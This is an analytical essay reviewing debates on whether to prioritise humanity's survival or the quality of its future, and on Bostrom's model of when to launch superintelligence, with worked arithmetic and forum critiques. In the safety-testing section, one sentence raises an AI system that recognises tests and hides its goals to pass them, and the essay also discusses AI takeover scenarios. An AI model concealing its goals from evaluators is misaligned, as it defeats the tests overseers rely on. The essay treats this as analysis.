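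But the figure has a consequence that many people would reject. On a scale built for expected value, someone who puts F at 10% must be indifferent between the future she expects if humanity survives and a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate, MacAskill thought it would be problematic to give up a very good society confined to the solar system for a similar gamble, with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a society just like it but 20 times the size. If value were proportional to size, that gamble would have twice the expected value of keeping the smaller society. He added that views on which extra size matters less and less also have serious problems, and that he isn't excited about any view.

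If extra size matters less, F is probably higher. With S still at 80%, an F of 50% would reduce the ratio from 36 to 4.

### Whether anyone can raise F

People could try to raise F by delaying or improving decisions that will be hard to reverse. The examples in *Beyond Existential Risk* include a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and dividing control of advanced AI among several companies and countries. MacAskill aims for a state he calls viatopia, in which society can guide itself towards a very good future without first deciding what that future is. Existential risk would be low, people with different moral views could flourish, and many options would remain open.

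The ratios of 8 and 36 compare equal amounts of progress, but progress on F may be much harder to make. MacAskill and Trammell think that if their case fails, this is probably why. They guess that work on F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on S and 10 to 100 times less tractable. They treat these guesses as roughly cancelling out, but the ranges are so wide that they may well not. Combining the least favourable figures for scale, neglect and tractability makes work on F about a fifth as valuable as work on S (1.9 × 10 ÷ 100). The most favourable figures make it about 98,000 times as valuable.

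They expect F to stay neglected because most people badly want to live, while few care whether people thousands of years from now make a subtle moral mistake. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them. Tremlett objected that officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller choices and that it can't be applied to extinction. Even if the trillion-dollar estimate is wrong, it seems right that people care more about their own survival than about subtle moral mistakes in the distant future.

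The same indifference makes F hard to improve. One country can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research on controlling AI without anyone else's agreement, but deciding who owns other star systems would probably take a treaty. People would also oppose some changes, for instance if giving rights to AI systems cost them money. Many of the decisions will arise only after AI is very powerful, when far more AI labour will be available to work on them and early human efforts may be irrelevant. Powerful AI may also arrive before a new field has had time to achieve anything.

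MacAskill and Trammell's best answer is that work on AI takeover looked just as hopeless about ten years earlier. They were very sceptical of it themselves, and say there are now dozens of organisations in the area that people can work for or donate to. Researchers made progress partly by studying early versions of the problem in existing AI systems, and could do the same for F by working on the values of current models or on rules about who may mine asteroids.

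In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised the worry that good changes would fade. MacAskill answered by appealing to lock-in, as he does against Maxipok, but Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction this century is at least as likely as lock-in. Tyler John, a researcher and grantmaker, said that attempts to change the long-run future are power grabs by people with particular values, a view he called cynical and oversimplified but roughly his own. If so, anyone who attempts this can expect rivals. The forum user jackva objected to the whole debate because few projects fall predictably on one side or the other. For example, a project that makes AI systems honest could raise both S and F.

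### If the future is already largely settled

F could also be hard to raise because people's efforts make little difference. In Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato compare two city councils about to vote on a bill, each with an even chance of passing it. The members of one council are undecided, while the members of the other will follow a mayor who has already decided, though campaigners don't know which way. Lobbying is much more useful in the first council.

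Moorhouse and Attubato treat F as the probability p that survivors reach a future at least half as good as a best feasible one. They suppose that a unit of effort changes the log odds of success by a fixed amount, so that it changes p itself in proportion to p(1 − p). If p is uncertain, the expected effect is proportional to

m(1 − m) − Var(p)

where m is the average of p and Var(p) is its variance, a measure of how widely the possible values are spread. Someone certain that p is 10% gets 0.09. Someone who gives a 90% chance to p being 1% and a 10% chance to its being 91% has the same average, but gets only 0.017. Most of her effort goes to waste because the future is nearly certain to be bad or nearly certain to be good.

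With Moorhouse's own, less extreme estimates, uncertainty reduces the expected effect of work on F by about 60%. The reduction for S is smaller because people have better evidence about survival, including from nuclear near misses. Work on S therefore looks about twice as good relative to work on F as it did before accounting for uncertainty. Moorhouse calls this a small change when everything else is so uncertain.

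Their way of measuring effort matters more than that adjustment. If the same effort changes the log odds of S and F by the same amount, work on F is worth (1 − F)/(1 − S) times as much as work on S. With S at 80% and F at 10%, that ratio is 4.5 rather than 36, and Moorhouse's adjustment lowers it to about 2. The ratio of 36 can guide the choice of what to work on only if removing 1% of F's shortfall is as easy as removing 1% of S's.

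### Existential impact and trajectory impact

A single action can raise S and lower F, as the world government does in MacAskill and Assadi's example. The 1% risk of extinction that it removes comes from small terrorist groups with biological weapons. The 5% loss of value comes from less cultural and moral diversity and from permanently heavier control over citizens. If F_b is the value of the future without this government, then

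- existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × F_b = +0.01 F_b
- trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 F_b − F_b) = −0.05 F_b

The world government causes an overall loss of 4% of F_b, yet it is the right choice under Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe. It would have to remove a 5% risk to break even.

The verdict depends on the danger lasting only one century. If the terrorists' weapons carried a 1% risk in every century, and only a world government could end it, humanity would have a 94% chance of surviving six centuries without one. The world government would then be the better choice, provided almost all the future's value lay beyond those six centuries. A permanent loss of quality has to be compared with all the risk an institution would remove, including the risk to later generations.

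The example shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer. But before giving up the rule, one reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, also wanted practical guidance that would lead to better choices. MacAskill and Assadi propose looking instead for "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Someone applying this rule would have to estimate small changes in F, which are harder to estimate than large changes in S.

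### The worlds that need saving

So far S and F have been separate numbers, but a badly governed world is probably both more likely to suffer a catastrophe and less likely to make good use of its survival. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two possible worlds, each equally likely to be ours.

| | Well-run world | Badly-run world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the future if people survive | 19% | 1% | 10% |
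| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% | 20% |

If someone's work averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, that is evidence about which world she lives in. The probability that the world is badly run and faces such a catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.38, or 0.19. The probability that it is well run and faces one is 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01. The chance that she lives in the badly-run world is therefore 0.19/0.20, or 95%, and the future she has saved has an expected value of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. An extra percentage point of survival is then worth about a fifth of what it would be if the future had the average value of 10%.

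F in their model is the expected value given survival, which is higher than the 10% average because well-run worlds survive more often. Of the 80% chance of surviving, 49 percentage points come from the well-run world and 31 from the badly-run one, so F is (0.49 × 19% + 0.31 × 1%)/0.80, or about 12%. The correct comparison is therefore between 12% and 1.9%, a slightly larger drop than in MacAskill and Trammell's figures. Removing all the risk would raise expected value from 0.096 to 0.100, a fifth of the gain you would get by multiplying the 20% risk by the average value of 10%.

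People working on survival should therefore favour projects that would help in well-run worlds. Cutting the risk by half a percentage point in the well-run world (0.005 × 0.19) is worth nearly five times as much as cutting it by two percentage points in the badly run one (0.02 × 0.01). Moorhouse's similar rule of thumb is to work on one factor as if the other will turn out well.

Danger and poor prospects may not always go together. Nobody knows how much a given amount of computing power could achieve with the best possible algorithms. If it could achieve a great deal, AI might become dangerous faster, but the same computing power could also produce much more of value once people had AI under control. The worlds at greatest risk would then also be the ones most worth saving. MacAskill and Trammell find this less convincing than the argument about badly run worlds, but they accept that the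 matter is debatable.

### When survival is unlikely

Someone who expects a catastrophe has more to gain from raising S. Work on survival can at most raise S to 1, which multiplies expected value by 1/S, or 1.25 if the risk is 20% and 100 if the risk is 99%. Work on F can multiply expected value by about 1/F, or 10 if F is 10%. A person who puts the risk at 99% might still prefer to work on F if she thought F was below 1%. In 2026 a critic of MacAskill's series argued that such a person would find it very hard to do anything useful.

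But F concerns only the worlds that survive. If survival is likely, most of these worlds will resemble the one people expect, so people can plan for them using familiar trends. If survival is very unlikely, planning is harder because something strange has probably happened in the worlds that survive, such as terrorists destroying the data centres or civilisation collapsing and losing most of its knowledge.

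Survival could even be evidence about morality. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that human minds are special in some way. If they are, superintelligence is hard to build and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. If they aren't, the chance is 1%. She also puts the probability that animals matter as much as people at 20% if human minds are special and 90% if they aren't. Her overall credence that animals matter equally is 55%, but it falls to 26% if she considers only the worlds where humanity survives. She would have to plan for those worlds using different moral beliefs from the ones she holds now.

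Surviving worlds would also differ greatly from one another. Governments might save humanity by responding sensibly to early accidents, or by blundering into a nuclear war that halted AI development. Giving governments more power over AI companies could improve the future in the first case and damage it in the second. Whatever event saved humanity might also destroy the laws and institutions that people had built to improve F, for example by wiping out the governments that had signed a treaty on space.

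This objection has less force if survival depends on one narrow piece of luck. Suppose a single AI system will decide everything, and its goals depend on the random numbers used to start its training, with a 1% chance of a safe result. The surviving worlds would then be ordinary apart from that luck, and people could prepare for them now. But most pessimists expect failure for broad reasons, such as competition between companies, and survival would usually require those conditions to change.

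Pessimism also weakens the argument about badly run worlds, which gives pessimists another reason to concentrate on survival. If the risk were 60% in the well-run world and 98% in the badly run one, survivors would mostly come from the well-run world, and F would be about 18%. A future saved from catastrophe would have an expected value of 7.8% instead of 1.9%, because catastrophe would now be common in well-run worlds too.

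### If failure is worth something

Some catastrophes might leave a future with real value. If Z is the expected value of the future after a catastrophe, it adds (1 − S) × Z to the total, and one more point of S is worth 0.01 × (F − Z). With F at 10% and Z at 4%, one more point of S is worth 60% as much as it would be if Z were zero. People could also try to raise Z. If S is 80%, one more point of Z is worth a quarter as much as one more point of F, but if S is 10%, it is worth nine times as much. MacAskill and Trammell therefore want developers to choose goals for AI that would produce a good future even if people lost control of it. For someone who thinks S is low, this could be a better use of time than work on F, though a developer who can't make AI obey people may not be able to give it good values either.

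In their own model, they avoid a separate Z by defining survival so broadly that a future counts as a failure only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. An AI takeover that left a future worth 0.5% of a best feasible one would therefore count as survival with a low F. Under Greaves's test, the same takeover would be an existential catastrophe, because it would reduce the future's expected value from 0.08 to 0.005, a loss of about 94%.

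Where MacAskill and Trammell draw this line affects their main result. Suppose half of a 20% risk consists of takeovers that leave a future worth 1%. If these takeovers count as failures worth nothing, S is 80%, F is 10% and the ratio is 36, as before. If they count as survival, S is 90%, F is 9% and the ratio rises to 91, although the dangers are the same. MacAskill and Trammell admit that their division can be unintuitive, but they couldn't find a better one. They considered separating futures that humans control from those humans don't, but found that line very blurry.

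People disagree even more about whether AI successors would be valuable at all. The symposium's question about extinction covered all intelligent life from Earth, including digital minds. A participant writing as finm put the chance of such an extinction this century at much less than 1%, reasoning that AI systems would almost certainly outlast any catastrophe they caused. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put it at about 90%. He thought AI successors would probably be neither alive nor morally important, so he counted a world containing only them as dead.

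Human extinction could also be less of a loss if another civilisation took our place. MacAskill and Trammell think that if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years available. Mogensen doubted this in the symposium because he thinks the kind of culture that lets humans accumulate technology is unlikely to evolve twice. MacAskill and Trammell also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if we were gone.

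Aliens reduce F because humanity would take some resources that aliens would have used just as well. On MacAskill and Trammell's simplified formula, if aliens would otherwise use half of the resources that humanity would, F falls from 10% to 7.7%. On the same formula, aliens lower the value of preventing some catastrophes more than others. They reduce the value of preventing a plague that would kill humanity by a quarter, because the plague would leave space free for them. They don't change the value of preventing a takeover by an AI system that would spread through space making something worthless, because the system would take resources from them as well, which makes its takeover worse than extinction.

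### If survival could be bad

A reader of MacAskill's summary of the series suggested two ways F could be negative. Most wild animals may have bad lives, and people may never find out how to help them. People might also create vast numbers of digital minds to use them, and those minds might suffer. The reader concluded that improving the future is a safer aim than making sure there is one.

MacAskill agreed with the main point but expected wild animals to be a tiny part of the future. The sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and digital minds could use that energy in places where no animal could live. This makes digital minds far more important than wild animals to the value of the future, for better or worse.

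Another reader replied that specific attempts to improve the future can easily backfire. Rights for digital minds might protect them from abuse, but if those minds soon outnumbered people and could vote, people would lose control of society. Some would welcome that if the digital minds were happy, and others would call it a catastrophe. The effect of preventing human extinction is clearer, even if it isn't certain to be good.

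Averting a catastrophe can be bad in expectation even when the future as a whole looks good. Suppose the badly-run world in the two-world example contains more suffering than happiness, and is worth −3% instead of 1%. F is still positive, at about 10%. But 95% of averted catastrophes happen in the badly-run world, so the expected value of the future after an averted catastrophe is −1.9%. That expected value is zero when the badly-run world is worth −1%, only two percentage points below MacAskill and Trammell's original figure. They mention this possibility, since a world close to catastrophe may also be one where people or AI systems threaten each other with suffering on a vast scale.

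No one can estimate the value of a badly run future to within two percentage points, so a person who cares only about the very long run could be unsure whether a general reduction in risk is good. That person would still have reason to protect the worlds that are going well. But few people care only about the very long run. The model leaves out everything before 2100, including the deaths of people now alive, and MacAskill grants that not wanting to die, or to lose everyone you love, is an important moral reason to prevent a catastrophe.

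## The view that the life expectancy of living people should decide

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, people it could have saved would die while it was delayed to make it safer. Those deaths carry almost no weight in arguments about the far future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when superintelligence should arrive if only existing people count. His 2003 argument for putting safety far ahead of speed had counted everyone who might ever live.

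He adopts the person-affecting view for the sake of the analysis and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He considers only "mundane" factors, which most educated people wouldn't find outlandish, so he leaves out aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He introduces the model by comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on the comparison. He adds that his results don't by themselves support any policy, because nobody controls the date of superintelligence and attempts to change it would have other effects.

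### Whether to launch at all

In the simplest version of the model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year. A person who faced that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average.

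If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily". The exact number matters little once it is large, since even 400 years would give a limit of 90%. But if AI could add only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It therefore matters much more whether AI would stop ageing or only cure some diseases.

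The general formula uses hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per year of dying, given survival so far, and if it is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by the hazard. Let m₀ and m₁ be the hazards before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now then beats never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If AI added only 20 years but made life twice as good, the limit would rise from 33% to 67%.

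In these formulas x is the chance of extinction, not of AI takeover. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance that a launched superintelligence is misaligned could be as high as 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. But this holds only if the survivors also live much longer. If they lived only the 40 more years they already expected, any chance of death would make the launch a loss.

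The formula also uses an average, which can hide who benefits. Suppose that only one person in ten received the new medicine and everyone else still had 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the risk limit would be 77%, but nine people in ten would gain nothing by taking that risk. One critic pointed out that, by the same calculation, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people to extend the lives of the other 3%. Bostrom told critics that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis.

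### How long to wait

Developers could also wait while researchers make the technology safer, though some people would die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant rate until the launch and that the risk of catastrophe falls by a constant proportion each year.

A simplified rule gives nearly the same answers as his model. Let h be the hazard before launch, p the current risk of catastrophe, and r the proportional rate at which that risk falls. Waiting a little longer reduces the risk at a rate of r × p. Meanwhile people die at a rate of h, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. The gain and the loss are equal when r × p = h × (1 − p), which gives

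p = h/(h + r)

Waiting pays until the risk has fallen to that level.

Suppose the annual death rate h is 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 remaining years, and the risk starts at 50%. If the risk falls at a rate r of 20% a year, waiting at first reduces it by 10 percentage points a year, while deaths during the wait offset 1.25 points of that gain. The break-even risk is 11%, which is reached after about 7.5 years. If r is 100%, the break-even risk is 2.4% and the wait is about 3 years. If r is 2%, the break-even risk is 56%, above the starting risk, so people should launch at once.

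These are continuous rates, so an r of 20% means the risk falls by about 18% over a year, and an r of 100% means it falls by 63%. The rule simplifies by ignoring the value of the years before launch and treating life afterwards as unlimited. Bostrom's exact break-even risk is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table compares the rule with the exact formula for a starting risk of 50%.

| Fall in risk over a year | Wait by the simplified rule | Wait in Bostrom's table |
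|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 9.1 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come when progress is fairly slow. If it is very fast, the job is soon done, and if it is almost zero, waiting achieves nothing. With a starting risk of 80%, the best wait is nothing if the risk falls by 0.1% a year, about 14 years if it falls by 1% or 10%, and about 2 years if it falls by 90%. (One entry in the table is a mistake. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years and not 14.3, as a commenter on the forum version noticed.)

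The starting risk affects how long people should wait but not the risk they should finally accept. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should wait 9.4 years if it starts at 50%, 13.8 years if it starts at 80% and 15.5 years if it starts at 95%. In each case they should launch when it reaches about 19%. If the risk falls more slowly, they should accept a higher one. The same commenter calculated that if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people should launch when it reaches 32%, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. Waiting for the risk to fall to 5% would take 45 years and reduce life expectancy to about 460 years, because two-thirds of the people now alive would die before the launch.

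A constant hazard of 2.5% overstates how deadly waiting is. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. His hazard is more than three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, though most of them lie decades ahead. If h is 0.76%, r is 20% and the risk starts at 50%, the simplified rule gives a wait of 13 years instead of 7.5. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best wait is somewhere between 7.5 and 13 years.

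The commenter also worried that the launch would never come, because people who repeated the calculation every year might always conclude that they should wait another three years. This doesn't follow as long as safety research makes progress. In the example with a wait of 7.5 years, the risk would be 41% after a year and the remaining wait would be 6.5 years. Bostrom describes a more realistic way the wait could last for ever, in which the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer a later date.

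### Discounting and better lives

People often care less about benefits that are further in the future. If someone discounts the future by 3% a year, a year of life a century from now is worth about 5% as much to her as a year now. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years about 18. Launching now then beats never launching only if the risk is below 44%, less than half the original limit.

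Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which makes launching more attractive. Finally, he assumes that each extra year is worth less than the one before. In the table below, the risk starts at 50% and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waits come from his tables, and the limits follow from his formulas.

| Assumption added | Risk below which launching now beats never launching | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 1% a year |
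|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 97% | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years worth less and less | 61% | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that such changes shift the answer in predictable directions without overturning it. That is fair for the waits in the third column, which stay between 7 and 11 years. It's less convincing when safety research is slow, because the best wait then goes from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to 4 years.

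Better lives can shorten the wait only so far. As the quality of life after launch rises without limit, the risk at which people should launch approaches

(m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

where ρ is the discount rate. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, this is 34%. Even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching at a 50% risk, because a short wait makes people more likely to reach that future.

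A higher discount rate can favor launching AI either later or sooner. If AI only extends life, a more impatient person wants to launch later, because most of the benefit is far away. If AI also makes life better straight away, she may want to launch sooner. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% then lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if AI only extends life, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life after launch is also twice as good.

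### How much an extra year is worth

Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. This suggests that they value the added years less than the years they already expect to live. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of x years is proportional to x^(1 − g). Here g measures curvature, or how quickly extra years lose value. At g = 0, every year counts the same. He uses 0.26 in his main results and also tries 0.15 and 0.35, a range he takes from studies in health economics. He applies the formula to quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) that he has already discounted.

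A simpler calculation shows how much the limit depends on g. Suppose there is no discounting, life after launch is no better than now, and a person would live for exactly 40 years without superintelligence or exactly 1,400 years with it. The limit is then 1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − g).

| Curvature g | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.26 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.75 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 30% |

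The limit stays at 90% or more within Bostrom's range, but it falls quickly at higher values of g and approaches zero as g approaches 1. His conclusion that even substantial risk aversion makes no radical difference therefore holds only for the values he tried.

People can estimate their own g by asking what risk of immediate death they would accept to double their remaining lifespan from 40 years to 80. At g = 0.26 the answer is 40%, which many people would find reckless. Someone who would accept no more than 5% has a g of about 0.93 and, by the same formula, should accept a 23% risk for 1,400 years. That is still a high risk, but it is far below the 93% given by g = 0.26. The studies that Bostrom relies on may be a poor guide here, because they concern lives of ordinary length and no one has experienced a 1,400-year life. The economist Charles Jones, whose models count consumption as well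 as lifespan, also found that the answer depends heavily on curvature.

### When safety research speeds up

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before there is a system that could be launched, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". In his model, the risk falls by 70% a year for about the first four months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

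The best moments to launch tend to come when a period of fast progress ends. If the system exists now and progress later slows to 5% a year, the best wait is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. After waiting 1.3 years, someone who started at 50% would still be launching at a risk of 26%.

People who could also choose how quickly to develop the system should often hurry. Suppose it would normally take ten years to build, and the risk would start at 50% and fall by 5% a year during that time. On Bostrom's figures, they should build it immediately if they can, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 8.7 years before it would normally have been ready. He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be 26%, compared with 16% if they took the full ten years and then paused for 1.3 years. The advice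 to save the pause for the end also depends on the windfall, whose size Bostrom assumed without any measurements.

Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead over its rivals, but he puts that lead at a few months. This might be enough for a pause of 3.6 months. A pause of 1.3 years would probably require government action or an agreement between rivals, and he warns that such pauses could drive the work into secret or military programmes or become permanent. Computer hardware could also improve during the pause, making progress dangerously fast when it ended.

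He then adds safety tests. Before any testing, people consider starting risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. They test the system each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%.

With tests, people can launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. Both are improvements by the model's standard, because people lose less time on systems that are probably safe. But Bostrom assumes that dangerous systems fail the tests more often than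 safe ones, and a system that recognised the tests and hid its goals might pass them all.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date for the average person isn't the best for everyone. Under the simplified rule, with a risk that starts at 50% and an r of 20%, someone with ten years left has a hazard of about 10% and should want to wait only 2 years. Someone with 65 years left, whose hazard is about 1.5%, should want to wait nearly 10. A real 20-year-old should want to wait even longer, since young people are much less likely to die in the next decade than a constant hazard implies. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

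Prioritarianism is the moral view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch because it gives more weight to the old, the sick and the poor. He says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, and so less time to wait, even though populations there are younger.

The argument depends on who counts as worse off. An 80-year-old has few years left but has already had many. Bostrom rejects the idea that people are better off merely because they have already lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it, since without it both would live equally long.

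The strongest challenge to an early launch comes from what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. For a 20-year-old who would reach 70 anyway, a successful launch would add better years but hardly any valuable extra ones, and she could lose fifty years if the launch failed. Bostrom accepts that this view makes the best wait significantly longer. He replies that old age seems to add little because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people still value being alive, though we can infer little from it about how they would value a fifth or a tenth century.

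### What living people want besides a long life

In the forum discussion, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a sum of QALYs leaves out much of what living people want, including that their children be happy, that the world not end, and that they understand the world they live in. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He said that AI could make the world easier to understand by explaining it better, and that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had put off and might never write.

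He expects people's concerns for their older and younger relatives roughly to cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while they might want an earlier one for hers. That may be true of love between people who are already alive, but a wish for humanity to continue has no obvious counterpart that would favor an earlier launch.

Even modest concern for later generations makes the best wait much longer. One commenter reran the basic model assuming that living people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for purely self-interested people is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that would wait 11 years and have a life expectancy of 1,008 years. The longer wait would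 reduce the risk from 19% to about 6%. People willing to give up half of their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's main table.

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival can use the same simplified rule, with h as the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1%, r is 20% and the risk from AI starts at 50%, waiting is worthwhile until the risk reaches 0.5%, which takes 23 years. With an h of 2.5%, people would launch after 7.5 years, at a risk of 11%.

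Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, went further than Kulveit and argued that the choice of moral view had decided the answer in advance. If only living people count and only AI can make them almost immortal, then they should obviously gamble. He thought that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He was also confident that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily.

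Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it could be one part of a more complicated view. He added that philosophers often work out what a single principle implies. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted this but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

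How much people care about the distant future is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. A commenter who sided with Bostrom cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Habryka cited climate policy and rules for storing nuclear waste for hundreds of years as evidence that people do care. Both could be right, since a person can care about future generations without being willing to give up much for them. The commenter's recalculation suggests that even a small willingness to sacrifice for them is enough to make the best wait years longer.

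In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Haggstrom criticizes the scope of Bostrom's work. He calls Bostrom's statement of what the work leaves out a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions by saying he was only exploring one view. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he publishes now and what he postpones. He also doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions their consent.

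Bostrom's title and abstract make the limits of his argument plain, but he isn't always as careful later. In the working paper he writes that it becomes "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum version he changed "clear" to "plausible", which better fits a result that depends on medicine that hasn't been invented yet.

Failure could also be worse than death, even for someone who cares only about her own future. One commenter feared that a few powerful people would control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In the model, a catastrophe means death and nothing worse. If failure instead meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, the limit in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 > 40 only when x is below 0.486.

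Other commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live much longer. Better medicine might slow ageing without it, and some people hope that cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death, will let later doctors revive them. Bostrom considers the possibility that the death rate falls before the launch. If the system exists now and the risk starts at 50%, a fall to the level of a healthy 20-year-old would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years if people discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. He models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a fall in the death rate is.

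In reply, Bostrom said that progress on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He agreed that success with either would be a good reason to wait longer. He also pointed out that living people face dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which could kill them even if humanity later recovered. If people were safe from both ageing and these dangers, he thought even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

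## How economists weigh prosperity against extinction

Bostrom measured the stakes mainly in years of life. Economists more often start with consumption, meaning what people can buy and use, and work out how much danger extra consumption would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who acts for everyone and can switch on an AI system that makes consumption grow by 10% a year. Each year the system runs, it carries a constant risk of ending humanity, for example 1%. The planner must decide how long to leave it on.

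### The model

To keep the mathematics simple, everything happens at once. The planner picks a number of years T, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk. The survivors then enjoy, for ever, the consumption that T years of growth would have produced, which is e^(0.1T) times today's level. The planner maximises

e^(−δT) × u(e^(0.1T))

where u is utility, the wellbeing a person gets from a year at a given level of consumption. Death counts as zero.

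Jones then needs to know how much people value being alive compared with being richer. The US government values each death prevented at about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, that comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 that Jones takes as average consumption.

One more year of AI therefore brings a chance δ of losing every future year, each worth six years' consumption, and adds 10% to consumption in all of those years. Starting is worthwhile if 6 × δ is less than 10%, which means a yearly risk below about 1.7%. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the planner should stop when

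value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six.

### Why curvature decides the answer

How long that takes depends on the utility function. Jones uses the standard one,

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + ln(c) when γ = 1

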